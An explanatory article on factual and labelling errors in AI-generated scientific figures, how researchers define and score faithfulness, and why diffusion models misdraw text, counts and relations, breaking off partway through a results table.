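# Visual hallucination in AI-generated technical images and the case for human review

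## What is visual hallucination in a technical image?

Visual hallucination in a technical image is content that looks plausible but is false or unsupported by the text or data behind the image. The problem has emerged as researchers have begun to use generative image models, which produce new pictures from written requests, for method diagrams, biological pathways, plots and graphical abstracts. These pictures can look professional even when a name, a count or an arrow is wrong.

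Chen (2026), in *Can AI Draw Science?*, asked several image generators to draw the PI3K/AKT/mTOR pathway, a chain of molecules that carries a growth signal from the surface of a cell to the machinery that makes the cell grow. Qwen-Image, an openly available model, returned a diagram with a believable layout and labels such as "mTJRC1" and "mTERC1". The pathway does contain a protein complex called mTORC1, but the two labels don't refer to anything real. Another label read "PI3P/AKT/MOTOR". The first part of this label is harder to recognise as an error because PI3P is a real substance, a lipid found in cell membranes, whereas PI3K is an enzyme. A reader who looked up PI3P would find an entry for it and might not notice the mistake.

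Qwen-Image is not among the leading generators of late 2026, and Chen's pilot covered only eight drawing tasks. A service built for scientific illustration spelled every required label in the same pathway correctly. One bad drawing from one model therefore doesn't show how often this failure happens, but it does show that readers can infer little about a drawing's content from its layout.

Misspellings are also easier to catch than other errors. *SciFig* (2026), which presents a system for drawing the figures of research papers, includes two failures that a spell-checker would miss. Both figures had a reasonable arrangement, spacing and routing of arrows. But one showed a small network of dots and lines with a dot missing, which misrepresented the structure the method works on. The other gave a wrong formula for the loss (the quantity that training reduces). To notice either error, a reader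 has to check the figure against the paper and have some idea of what the method does.

Good layout can also mislead the software that scores such figures. In *SciDiagBench*, a test set for diagram-drawing systems, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) worried that an automatic judge would let a tidy layout make up for a wrong dependency because the layout is more conspicuous. They therefore score layout separately from logical accuracy, and the appearance of each element separately from the accuracy of what it conveys.

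### Images that explain and images that serve as evidence

A technical image is one meant to convey specific information. Wang and colleagues sorted 291 diagrams from the research literature into 11 types by structure and purpose, including timelines, branching lineages, computer architectures, experimental set-ups, graphical abstracts that summarise a paper, and mechanism diagrams that show what causes what. Which errors are serious depends on the type. A technical roadmap fails if a step is missing or out of order, and a worked example fails if it shows data the method would not produce.

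All of these are explanatory images. They help a reader understand a claim, but the proof is in the text or the measurements. Evidence images, by contrast, are records of what somebody observed. Examples include micrographs, clinical photographs and western blots (laboratory images that show which proteins a sample contains).

When an explanatory image is wrong, people learn the wrong thing from it. Two chemists, Audrey Moores of McGill University and Vânia Zuin Zeidler of Leuphana University, have called on their profession to ban generative AI for any picture of a molecule or element, according to Chemistry World's *The chemistry community should ban drawing chemical structures with generative AI*. They had found many incorrect structures in presentations and conference materials, and they fear for the education of the next generation of scientists. *DisciplineGen-1M* (2026), a large dataset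 of pictures for many academic subjects, reflects a similar concern. Its review instructions call for treating each diagram as a textbook illustration from which a student might study, and rejecting it for any factual error, however good it looks. Still, the damage can in principle be repaired, because the source exists and somebody can compare the figure with it and correct the label.

Correction of that kind cannot make a generated image valid evidence. A micrograph drawn by a model is false as evidence even if every cell has the right shape and every label the right spelling, because nobody saw those cells through a microscope. Accurate detail only makes the deception harder to see. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity quoted in Dementia Researcher's *Three tips to avoid AI image mistakes in science*, thinks that "we can no longer distinguish fake from real". The same article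 describes a study that the New England Journal of Medicine retracted in April 2026 for image manipulation, in a case that centered on the numbers on a tape measure. VentureBeat's *Science journal retracts peer reviewed article containing AI generated nonsensical images* covers the field's best-known embarrassment, a rat with nonsense labels published in a Frontiers journal, but that image was an explanatory figure.

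Plots have features of both kinds. A program draws them without a camera or microscope, yet readers treat the height of a bar as a finding. Wang and colleagues left plots, chemical structures and mechanical drawings out of their test set because exact or specialised software makes them better. They also left out photographs, because a photograph needs a sensor. The chemists' proposed ban covers some of the same types of image.

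### Two uses of one term

Researchers use "visual hallucination" for two different failures. In the first, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text, describes an image incorrectly. For example, when asked what is on the table in a photograph of an empty table, it may mention a cup. In the second, an image generator produces an incorrect image from a correct description, such as a diagram of the mTOR pathway that contains "mTJRC1".

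Both failures can occur in one system. Some drawing systems use a VLM to inspect each draft, and if the VLM wrongly detects an arrow that the generator left out, the omission goes uncorrected. We can call the VLM's error "misreading" and reserve "visual hallucination" for the generator's.

In *PaperBanana*, Zhu, Meng and colleagues (2026) are concerned with the generator's failure. They work at Google Cloud AI Research and Peking University, and their system draws a figure from a caption and a paper's description of its method. Their impact statement acknowledges the potential for "visual hallucination" (the quotation marks are theirs) "or unfaithful representation of technical details". They say users must "reject blind reliance and maintain rigorous human oversight" to protect the scientific integrity of published illustrations.

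The warning deserves attention even though it is only two sentences long, cites no incident, and appears in a part of the paper where authors routinely put cautions. Its authors used PaperBanana to draw several of their own paper's figures, including the system overview, so they are not hostile to the practice. They also concede in the body of the paper that its diagrams are still less faithful than human ones. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI across the whole research process, finds the same imbalance well beyond figures, with AI often able to produce plausible research outputs faster than it can establish that they are correct.

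The word "hallucination" has stuck, though some people object to it. A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, but an image generator does not perceive anything. The word also suggests a temporary disturbance in a system that otherwise sees clearly, whereas the same process produces both the correct labels and the wrong ones. Critics often prefer "confabulation" or "fabrication". For figures, a more practical complaint is that the word fits invented content far better than missing content. The lost dot in the *SciFig* example is an omission, which Zhu and colleagues' other phrase, "unfaithful representation", describes better. Using that phrase still requires working out exactly what an image must get right to count as faithful.

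### How a program makes a figure

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Engineers train the model by adding noise to many captioned pictures and adjusting the model until it can estimate the added noise. When a user requests a drawing, a numerical encoding of the request guides each step towards a picture that fits the words. The model does not look up molecules in a list, and it generates labels in the same way as the rest of the picture.

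The large companies have since tied image generation to language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Introducing 4o image generation* (2025), OpenAI announced that it had built its most advanced image generator into GPT-4o, then its general-purpose model. It admitted that generative models could "conjure surreal, breathtaking scenes" but struggled with "workhorse imagery", the logos and diagrams that people use to share information. Combining the two technologies allows a language model to determine what belongs in a figure before any drawing starts. *S1-Omni-Image* (2026) describes a model for scientific pictures that first plans the scientific entities, the relations between them and the layout. The plan then guides an image decoder, the component that produces the picture. The decoder may itself use diffusion, so the two methods overlap. A good plan helps, but the decoder can still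 draw it incorrectly or produce a polished picture from a mistaken plan.

In rendering by code, a language model writes a short program that ordinary software turns into an image, instead of generating the pixels directly. The program might use Matplotlib for plots or TikZ for diagrams in scientific typesetting, or it might be written in SVG, a format that stores a picture as a list of shapes and text. The letters come from a font, so a label reads mTORC1 if the program contains "mTORC1". The software calculates the height of each bar from the number in the program. Zhu and colleagues used this method for statistical plots. They also tried an image model, which produced more attractive plots and represented sparse data faithfully, but its plots of dense or complex data contained made-up numbers and repeated elements.

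Zhu and colleagues find code too limited for the specialised icons and custom shapes now common in AI papers, so they draw method diagrams with an image model. Code that runs without errors can also produce a wrong figure, for example by attaching an arrow to the wrong box. *DisciplineGen-1M* has a standing instruction for cases where the TikZ code compiles but the reviewer rejects the figure. The instruction includes the rendered image so that each fault can be traced to the line responsible in the next attempt.

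Many systems combine these methods. Wu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) recount in *PaperBanana-Interact* that early systems for scientific diagrams typically wrote code, while several recent ones give a carefully prepared description directly to an image model. One system they cite drafts the diagram in code and then refines it with a generative model. That ought to combine the strengths of both methods, though the refinement can in principle undo the exactness of the coded draft.

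### The leading generators and their makers' cautions

OpenAI released its newest image models on 4 November 2026. In *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the company reports usage of 4 billion images a week across its products. It does not say how many are technical, but even a tiny share would be a great many diagrams.

OpenAI's developer documentation, *Image generation*, shows how closely the language model and the image model now work together. A developer can have a conversational model call the image model as a tool, then request changes to the picture over several turns. A setting named "complexity" controls how much the image model plans before it renders. OpenAI recommends higher values for dense text, complex layouts and relationships between objects, which are common features of scientific diagrams, but warns that these values can also slow the work and introduce unwanted changes.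 The newest models can also produce SVG files. Google similarly uses one family of models for planning and drawing. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* describes the company's image generators as built on Gemini, its main language model.

Commercial models make these errors too. *Knowledge Visualization* (2026) classified the failures of two open image generators and two closed ones, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. All four produced garbled text, the open ones more often. The most common fault in all four was a missing or superfluous object. OpenAI has released several image models since that comparison, so the balance between faults may have shifted.

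OpenAI's public statements about accuracy have mostly been about improvement. When it launched Images 2.0 in April 2026, it promised accurate, complex charts and scientific diagrams, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That’s Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026). It also cautioned that diagram labels, especially those that depend on precise arrows and references to parts, may still need human review, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*. By September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported more accurate content in images that include real-world information, without a comparable caution.

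The safety document for that release, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, likewise mentions better accuracy in infographics. But its published tests measure whether the model produces forbidden material, such as sexual, hateful or violent images, and whether it could assist with biological or cyber attacks. None counts wrong labels or misplaced arrows. For the November models, OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises users to refine one thing at a time and "inspect the result".

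## When does a technical image count as unfaithful?

Checking a generated figure requires something to compare it with. Zhu and colleagues describe drawing a figure as *I* = *f*(*S*, *C*), where *I* is the image, *S* is the source containing the information to show, and *C* is the communicative intent, which sets how much of the source the figure should cover and what it should emphasise. For a diagram of a method, the source is the part of the paper that describes the method, and the caption expresses the intent, for example "Overview of our framework". For a plot, the source is a table of data, and the intent is a brief description of the desired plot.

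A missing detail doesn't by itself make a technical image unfaithful, because no readable figure can show everything in a long source. In the 292 diagram tasks that Zhu and colleagues assembled, the source averages about 3,020 words and the caption about 70. Whether an omission makes the image unfaithful depends on what the figure is meant to show. A figure captioned "How growth signals reach AKT" can stop at AKT, but stopping there would make a figure captioned "The complete pathway" unfaithful.

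The formula is slightly misleading because a mathematical function gives one output for each input, while a source has many correct drawings. In Chen's example, a diagram of a CAR-T cell, an immune cell engineered to attack cancer, can show the cell on the left or the right and use different icons for its receptor and still be accurate. Comparing a figure with a single approved drawing would count harmless differences as errors, so a definition of faithfulness has to specify what all the correct drawings have in common.

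### All the facts and only the facts

One answer is forty years old. Mackinlay (1986), in *Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information*, described a program that designed charts automatically. The program needed a rule for rejecting unsuitable designs, and his rule has two conditions. A type of chart can express a set of facts if some chart of that type

1. encodes every fact in the set, and
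2. encodes no fact outside the set.

Mackinlay applied the rule to types of chart, but the same conditions can be used to test a single image. An image that leaves something out breaks the first condition, and one that includes something made up breaks the second.

An image can fail the second condition even when every value and label in it is correct. Mackinlay considered a bar chart of cars and the countries they come from, in which each bar ends at the correct country. People read a longer bar as a larger amount, so the chart suggests that American cars rank above the others, although the countries have no such order. He recommended plain marks instead of bars, and warned that extra information is "potentially dangerous, because it may not be correct".

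He treated effectiveness, meaning how accurately people can read a chart, as a separate matter. A scatter plot with a name beside every point is a bad chart if the names overlap and nobody can find a particular car, but it may still be faithful because it expresses all the facts.

Mackinlay's rule suits a table, in which anyone can list the facts. It is harder to apply to ten pages of prose. The rubric that Zhu and colleagues wrote for judging method diagrams is looser about omissions. It encourages simplification, such as a single block for a standard component, provided that the diagram preserves the core logic and the interactions between components. But every element drawn must have a "direct, non-contradictory basis in the text". A diagram fails outright if it:

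- invents a component or connection;
- contradicts the described flow or lacks a necessary connection;
- strays from the scope of the caption;
- contains nonsense text or fake notation.

The rubric therefore relaxes "all the facts" but keeps "only the facts" almost intact. For statistical plots, Zhu and colleagues apply nearly all of Mackinlay's rule. They instruct the critic, the model that inspects each draft, to make sure that every data point appears with its correct value and that the plot contains no invented data.

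Under the looser rubric, people can disagree about which connections are "core" or "necessary". In *Sivia*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) decided which relations were required before any figures were drawn. For each of 445 research papers, a language model drafted 5 to 14 relations that the overview figure had to show, each tied to a passage in the source. Three people then checked the resulting images against these lists.

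Yuan and colleagues also define a relation as the participants, the operation or object that connects them, the direction, and any condition or stage that the source specifies. Writing code from a plan and checking code against a plan are thus different relations, although both connect code with a plan. A figure that joins a box for the code and a box for the plan with an unlabelled line shows neither relation.

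A checklist reduces disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. In a later experiment by Yuan and colleagues, two raters independently chose the same label for 85% of relations, and a third person settled the rest. The experiment's main score, the share of required relations drawn correctly, covers only Mackinlay's first condition. An invented arrow lowers the score only if it spoils one of the relations on the list.

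### True to the source and true to the world

An image is faithful if it agrees with its source, and factual if it agrees with the world, whatever the source contains. Faithfulness and factuality often coincide, so it is easy to mistake a test of one for a test of the other.

Lim, Choi and Shim built a factuality test called I-HallA in *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* (2025). They took 200 prompts from science and history textbooks, mostly from figure captions, and had five image generators draw each one. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five multiple-choice questions for each prompt about what a correct picture should show, and human reviewers revised them. GPT-4o then answered the questions based on each picture. A picture's score is the share of correct answers.

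One prompt was "A molecule of methane". GPT-4o answered yes when asked whether the generated picture contained a molecule. When asked how many hydrogen atoms were attached to the central atom, it chose "None of the above", although methane has four. The picture gets the chemistry wrong without contradicting the prompt, which doesn't mention the number of atoms.

DALL-E 3, the best of the five generators, scored 0.66 on science and 0.67 on history. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the lowest science score, 0.31. Real figures, nearly all from the textbooks, scored 0.86 on science and 0.87 on history. When all five answers had to be right, DALL-E 3 passed on 23% of science prompts and the real figures passed on only 52%. Since the real figures are presumably correct, many of their failures must come from the questions or from GPT-4o's reading of the pictures.

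The scores also probably show the generators near their worst, because Lim and colleagues selected the image with the most pronounced error for each prompt and generator. Those generators are now old. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025) reran the test on newer ones and concluded that strong generators had already learned most of the facts in it. I-HallA is now more useful for its distinction between matching a prompt and being correct than for its ranking of models.

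Lim, Ham and colleagues (2026) later measured that distinction in *FAGER*. They reused 99 of the science prompts, each with a correct picture and a wrong one by DALL-E 3, and scored both pictures with VQAScore, an existing measure of how well a picture matches its prompt. VQAScore rated the correct picture at least as highly as the wrong one in only 37% of cases. Their own measure, which first works out the facts that a prompt implies, did so in 73%.

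An image can also be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. Suppose a paper reports experiments on the pathway as far as mTORC1, and the generator adds an arrow from mTORC1 to S6K1, a protein further down the chain. The arrow is correct, but the paper doesn't mention S6K1. The addition might be welcome in a lecture slide, but in a figure that summarises the paper's results, it attributes a finding to the study that isn't there.

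The shorter the source, the more a checker has to rely on factuality. A full description of a method may be enough to check almost every detail of a diagram, but the phrase "a molecule of methane" is enough to check hardly any. A picture that showed only what that phrase states would be useless.

### Kinds of error

The table gives an example of each main kind of error and the part of Mackinlay's rule it breaks. Several of the categories come from SciDraw-Bench, Chen's set of drawing tasks.

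| Error | Example | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled label | "mTJRC1" in place of "mTORC1" | Both |
| Invented entity | A "verifier" box in a method that has no verification step | Only the facts |
| Omission | A figure of a phone-operating program that lacks the step in which it observes the result of each action | All the facts |
| Reversed or inverted relation | An arrow that shows PTEN activating PIP3, which it inhibits | Both |
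| Wrong count or value | Methane without its four hydrogen atoms | Both |
| Broken disciplinary convention | A cell membrane without the double layer that biologists expect | Depends on how readers interpret it |

A reversed relation has its arrow pointing the wrong way. An inverted relation connects the right things in the right direction but shows the opposite effect, such as activation in place of inhibition. Both are broadly connectivity errors, but a person who checks only where the arrows start and end will miss an inversion.

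The categories overlap. In Chen's example, PI3K is mislabelled "PI3P", which is a garbled label but also the name of a real, irrelevant substance. Wang and colleagues list another fault that could fit two categories. A diagram may use different pictures for one concept, and a reader may then count two things where the source has one.

Omissions deserve particular attention. In Yuan and colleagues' study of 445 papers, they made up 63% of the judgements in which a required relation was not correct.

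Conventions are the most disputed category. Lim and colleagues, in *FAGER*, separate them from facts. A picture of a water molecule is wrong if it lacks two hydrogen atoms, one oxygen atom or a bent shape, but coloring the oxygen red is only a common convention. Chen, by contrast, deducts points for broken conventions. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we ask what a reader would conclude. A green oxygen atom clearly labeled "O" doesn't mislead readers. But biologists conventionally draw inhibition as a line with a blunt end, so using an ordinary arrowhead instead changes the content, because readers would conclude that one molecule activates another.

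The same kind of error can be more serious in one diagram than in another. Wu and colleagues developed a three-level scale to classify 3,518 requirements for diagrams by the effect of violating them. A *critical* violation makes the figure scientifically, mathematically or structurally incorrect. A *communicative* violation leaves it technically correct but confusing or easy to misinterpret. A *stylistic* violation only makes it less attractive or polished. A missing arrow may be critical in a pathway but communicative in a diagram whose layout already makes the order obvious.

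Only the critical level clearly concerns faithfulness, and its boundary with the communicative level is uncertain. Mackinlay's bar chart of cars is technically correct because each bar ends at the right country. But if most readers still infer a ranking, it makes more sense to treat the ranking as part of what the chart conveys and call the error critical.

### A worked example

Suppose a source states six relations in the PI3K/AKT/mTOR pathway:

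1. RTK, a receptor on the surface of the cell, activates PI3K.
2. PI3K produces PIP3, a lipid in the cell membrane.
3. PTEN inhibits the signal by removing PIP3.
4. PIP3 activates AKT.
5. AKT activates mTORC1.
6. mTORC1 activates S6K1.

A generated figure spells all seven names correctly and draws relations 1, 2, 4 and 5 correctly. But it inverts relation 3, so that PTEN appears to activate PIP3. It also omits the arrow from mTORC1 to S6K1 and adds an unsupported one from AKT to S6K1.

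Precision is the share of relations in the figure that the source supports. The figure contains six relations (four correct, one inverted and one invented), so its precision is 4/6. Recall is the share of relations in the source that the figure shows correctly. The source has six, and the figure shows four of them correctly, so recall is also 4/6. The inverted relation lowers both numbers because it is a false relation in place of a true one. The omission lowers only recall, and the invention lowers only precision. Checking only the labels would reveal none of these errors.

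The fractions don't show how much harm each error could do. PTEN normally restrains growth, and many cancers have lost it. A student who believed this figure would conclude that PTEN drives growth and that blocking it with a drug might slow a tumour. The misplaced arrow to S6K1 is also wrong, but it still correctly places AKT upstream of S6K1.

In *DiagramEval*, Liang and You (2025) turned this kind of comparison into an automatic score. They treat a diagram as a graph, with pieces of text as nodes and arrows as directed edges. The software matches the nodes of a generated diagram with those of a human-drawn one and calculates precision, recall and F1, an average of the two that is low if either is low. It then does the same for paths, where a path exists from one node to another if a reader can get there by following one or more arrows. Liang and You chose paths over single arrows because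 generated diagrams often skip a minor intermediate step, an omission they consider normally acceptable.

That tolerance can hide errors, as the pathway example shows. In the correct graph, 19 ordered pairs of nodes have a path between them. The faulty figure has 18 of these pairs, missing only the path from mTORC1 to S6K1, and adds none. Path precision is therefore 18/18, recall is 18/19 and F1 is about 0.97. The invented arrow does not lower the score because the correct graph already has a path from AKT to S6K1 through mTORC1. The inversion does not lower it either, because the edges record direction but not whether an arrow means activation or inhibition. If the figure had instead drawn the PTEN arrow backwards, F1 would have fallen to about 0.78.

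So a path score of this kind can overlook the most harmful error in a biological figure, but it still improves on measures of general resemblance. Liang and You show a diagram that contained all the expected text but no clear flow. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well an image fits a description, gave it a perfect 1, while its path F1 was 0. On 50 diagrams that two researchers also rated, the node and path scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.43 and 0.41, compared with 0.11 and 0.08 for two versions of CLIPScore. The node and path correlations are still modest, and some of the disagreement may come from the language model that extracts the arrows. Because the standard is a human drawing, a correct diagram can also lose points for reasonable differences in content.

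*MMMG* (2025) uses another graph-based score, which depends on how many changes would turn the image's graph into a reference graph. But the software builds the image's graph by looking only for elements of the reference graph, so an invented arrow is left out and can't lower the score. To catch all three errors in the pathway figure, a checker would need to record the type of each relation, as Yuan and colleagues do, and also look for relations that aren't on any list.

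### Hard cases

Diagrams often show a single arrow from AKT to mTORC1, although AKT acts on mTORC1 through other proteins. Whether this shortcut is faithful depends on what the figure is for. Similarly, Mackinlay's program could plot car prices against mileage without naming the cars, but only if the request allowed it to omit the names. A research figure can leave out the intermediate proteins if its caption presents it as an overview of the pathway, but not if the caption says it explains how AKT activates mTORC1, because those proteins are the explanation. Even an overview shouldn't omit something if that makes the rest of the picture misleading. Leaving out PTEN, for instance, would make the pathway appear to have nothing to inhibit it.

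A rule that requires a basis in the text for every element makes more sense if it covers only elements that readers will take as information. Otherwise it would forbid decorative icons, such as a small robot beside the words "language model". In one of Mackinlay's own charts, the marks are moved up and down so that they don't cover each other, and he notes that their height encodes nothing. Decorative icons are acceptable for the same reason, unless they suggest something false, as a DNA double helix would on a step that handles only proteins.

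An ornament that looks like a chart is riskier. A graphical abstract might show three rising bars in one corner with no numbers in the source to match them. The designer may have meant the bars as a symbol for "analysis", but readers normally interpret bar heights as quantities. Adding an axis, a value or the word "ours" under the tallest bar would turn the ornament into an invented result. A plain icon in a box marked "statistics" is probably harmless, though a figure loses nothing by leaving it out. Zhu and colleagues are strict about illustrative content in general, and require their critic to check that example formulas and attention maps (pictures of which parts of an input a model weighs most heavily) are factually correct.

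A figure can represent its source faithfully and still be false if the source is mistaken. If a manuscript accidentally states that PTEN activates PIP3, a figure with that arrow matches the manuscript but misinforms anyone who trusts it. The figure still counts as a visual hallucination, but redrawing it won't help until somebody corrects the manuscript. A generator might instead draw the relation found in textbooks, making the figure true but inconsistent with its own paper. An author who compared the two would notice the discrepancy and could trace it to the error in the text. If the generator copies the mistake, the figure and the text agree, and only someone who knows the biology will notice that both are wrong.

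## Why do image generators draw wrong labels, counts and relations?

An image generator can learn what an arrow looks like without learning where the arrow belongs. Most research into why this happens uses small diffusion models trained on simple shapes, digits or photographs of hands. Because the researchers know the rule behind every training picture, they can check each output against it and sometimes work out the ideal behaviour mathematically. Nobody can do that for a commercial generator, so separate evidence is needed to show that the same causes apply there.

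### How a diffusion model removes noise

For each training picture, the software chooses a noise level at random and mixes the picture with noise:

noisy picture = √*a* × picture + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The number *a* is close to 1 when the picture is almost clean and close to 0 when it is almost all noise. A neural network estimates the noise from the noisy picture and the noise level. The software squares the error at each pixel, adds up the squares and adjusts the network to reduce the total. Subtracting the estimated noise from the noisy picture gives an estimate of the clean picture.

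To generate an image, the original method, DDPM, typically uses the trained network to remove noise in 1,000 steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one. Faster methods often take 25 to 100 larger steps, usually without fresh noise.

When several clean pictures fit the same noisy one, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average. For example, if a half-finished label could still become either "PI3K" or "PIP3", the third character of the average is a blur of "3" and "P", and the fourth is a blur of "K" and "3". Later steps sharpen both characters. If they sharpen independently, the label may end up as "PI33" or "PIPK", with well-formed characters that spell neither name.

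The training objective contains no separate term for spelling, number or direction. A network that estimated the noise perfectly for all possible correct pictures would still follow every rule those pictures share. But a real network has only a finite set of examples, and fitting those perfectly would make it reproduce them. To be useful, it has to produce new pictures that follow the same rules.

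Small errors also carry forward, because each step starts from the previous step's output. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on the gap between generated and real pictures. This limit adds the errors of all the steps to any mismatch in the starting noise.

### Blends of neighbouring examples

One possible explanation for these errors is that models generate outputs that fall between the kinds of example in their training data. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) first studied a model that generated single numbers instead of pictures. Its 50,000 training numbers were clustered around 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The training data contained nothing like 1.5, which is ten standard deviations from the nearest cluster. Yet when the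 researchers drew 100 million numbers from the model, some fell between the clusters.

They call this mode interpolation, where a mode is a cluster of similar examples. Blends became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps and wider gaps between clusters. For instance, when the third cluster was moved from 3 to 4, the model generated far fewer numbers between it and the second cluster. In a two-dimensional version with 25 clusters on a square grid, blends appeared only between nearest neighbours.

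The cause in these toy cases is fairly clear. Near the end of denoising, a number just below 1.5 should move down towards 1 and a number just above it should move up towards 2, so the correct direction flips abruptly at the midpoint. The network learned a gradual change instead, and it pushed numbers near the midpoint too weakly in either direction. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's estimate with the exact mathematical answer, the blends disappeared.

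The evidence is less direct for pictures. Aithal and colleagues trained another model on images with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and about 5% of its outputs contained two of the same shape. The extra shapes were not blurred mixtures, so the blending can't have happened pixel by pixel. When the researchers mapped the network's internal representations, they found the two-square pictures between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. This fits their account, although such maps can distort distances. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands also drew some hands with missing or extra fingers, and the researchers suggest that mode interpolation may cause the same fault in large generators.

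The researchers also used their account to detect blends. At each step, the noise estimate implies a finished picture, which settles down for normal outputs but keeps changing for blends. They measured the variance of this picture over a range of steps and discarded the outputs with the highest values. This removed 95% or 96% of the hallucinations in the three synthetic datasets and kept at least 95% of the valid outputs. On about 130 hand images that they labelled themselves, it removed 80% of the bad hands and kept 81% of the good ones.

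The method needs the intermediate steps, so someone who has only the finished picture can't use it. It also depends on the generator's estimate changing between steps. If the generator has learned a false relation from its training pictures, it may settle on the wrong arrow as quickly as on a right one.

Later work has both extended and challenged the idea. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) compares DDPM, the original method, with DDIM, a common faster method that adds no fresh noise. Under DDIM, a picture near the midpoint between two modes can get stuck there, whereas the fresh noise in DDPM can move it away. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) instead attributes malformed objects to unstable regions in what the model has learned, where pictures can vary in ways that real ones don't. The cause of extra fingers is therefore still disputed,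 though the cause of the stray numbers is well established.

### Characters that form separately

A generated label can have perfect letters in an impossible order, which mode interpolation doesn't easily explain. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* that the network forms each character mostly from the noise in that character's own area, a tendency they call local generation bias.

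To measure it, they choose a region *R*, such as the area of one character, and calculate how strongly the network's output there responds to each pixel of the noisy input. These responses form a table, *J*. The Local Dependency Ratio is the share of the response that comes from inside the region:

LDR(*R*) = average of ‖*J*ᵣ‖² / ‖*J*‖²

Here *J*ᵣ is the part of the table for input pixels inside *R*, ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries, and the average is over many noisy pictures. A ratio of 1 means that no pixel outside *R* affects the output there. If every pixel had the same influence, the ratio for a region covering a quarter of the picture would be 0.25.

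In the parenthesis test, each training picture showed a row of 8 or 16 parentheses with an even number of each kind. Lu and colleagues used a U-Net, a type of network that shrinks a picture and then enlarges it. The network soon drew clear parentheses, but half of its rows broke the even-number rule, as half of random rows would. It never improved on rows of 16, and although it eventually memorised the training rows of 8, a quarter of its outputs at that length still broke the rule.

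In the four-digit test, each picture had a handwritten digit in each corner, and the top two always had the same sum as the bottom two, as in 2 + 9 = 7 + 4. Of the 670 combinations that satisfy this rule, Lu and colleagues held out 200 and trained on the rest. The U-Net followed the rule in 20.6% of its pictures, whereas four random digits would follow it 6.7% of the time. A diffusion transformer, whose design lets every part of a picture influence every other, followed it in about 90%. But the transformer had mostly memorised sums from its training set, since fewer than 0.5% of either network's outputs were valid combinations from outside that set.

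The ratio stayed above 0.75 for the U-Net but fell for the transformer just as its accuracy rose. Both networks could in principle combine information from the whole picture, so Lu and colleagues blame how training proceeds rather than a limit of the design.

Their explanation depends on how much one symbol reveals about another. In the parenthesis test, any two symbols are statistically independent, and only the complete row shows whether the count is even. Lu and colleagues prove that under this condition, a simple two-layer network drifts towards a ratio of 1 early in training. The sum test doesn't quite meet the condition because each digit carries some information about its neighbour. For example, a top row of 9 and 9 allows only one bottom row, while 9 and 0 allows ten. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the sum test, even though the networks failed in a similar way.

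Diffusion models can learn some rules. In a further experiment, the U-Net learned to produce new rows of correctly nested parentheses. Every closing parenthesis in such a row matches an earlier opening one, so the first symbol must open and the last must close. The models seem to have most trouble when the rule cannot be seen in any small part of the picture.

Real words fall somewhere in between, because letters in English do a lot to predict the letters next to them. A model trained on pictures of 1,000 common words for a time produced misspellings such as "profesing" and "methor", then began to copy its training words. Chen's "mTJRC1" looks like the same kind of error, but the resemblance doesn't establish the cause.

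Lu and colleagues also estimated the ratio in two large generators, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, as each drew a blackboard with formulas. In FLUX.1 it fell from 0.93 at the start to 0.80 near the end. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 it fell from 0.97 to 0.45, a drop the researchers could not explain. These numbers are only weak evidence that the bias causes misspellings in large models, because the ratio measures only influence through the picture, and a written request can coordinate letters without it. The researchers also don't report the ratio for correctly spelled text, which could be just as high.

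### Exact proportions and counts

Diagrams and plots also depend on exact quantities. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn them, using four kinds of simple picture, each with a coarse rule and a fine one. In one kind, the sun and a pole's shadow had to be on opposite sides of the pole (coarse), and the shadow's length had to match the sun's position exactly (fine). The others required a set ratio between two circles, between two squares, or between rectangles at different distances.

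The models almost never broke the coarse rules, with one violation in 8,000 generated pictures, though between 25% and 42% of the pictures in each task were missing an element or otherwise impossible to measure. They followed the fine rules less reliably. Han and colleagues measured how closely the pictures kept to the required proportion using *R*², which is 1 when the measurements lie exactly on a straight line. The training pictures scored close to 1, but the generated ones scored from 0.57 for the circles to 0.85 for the shadows. Only ten shadow pictures came within 1% of the correct geometry, but the *R*² values are more informative because that test is severe for images 32 pixels wide, where a single pixel can change a shadow's length by about 10%.

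In the shadow task, ten times as much training data, larger networks, more training and higher resolution made little difference. Han and colleagues also give a proof that a diffusion model's error on such a rule cannot fall to zero. But the proof applies to a network that handles each patch of the picture separately. Real networks can compare patches, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

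If the finding carries over to plots, it would explain why a generated bar chart can have its bars in the right order but at the wrong heights. Zhu and colleagues' image model made up numbers in dense plots, though they didn't investigate the cause.

To study counting, Fu and colleagues trained models on three sets of pictures: simple shapes; rendered scenes with mugs, apples and clocks; and photographs of hands. No picture in the first two sets showed more than one object of a kind, and every hand had five fingers. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures with a wrong count and, for hands, also the percentage too malformed to count. The fast method here is equivalent to DDIM.

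| Method | Shapes | Household objects | Hands | Hands too malformed to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 25 steps | 3.47 | 9.95 | 12.95 | 18.06 |
| Fast, 100 steps | 2.32 | 8.90 | 14.55 | 10.63 |
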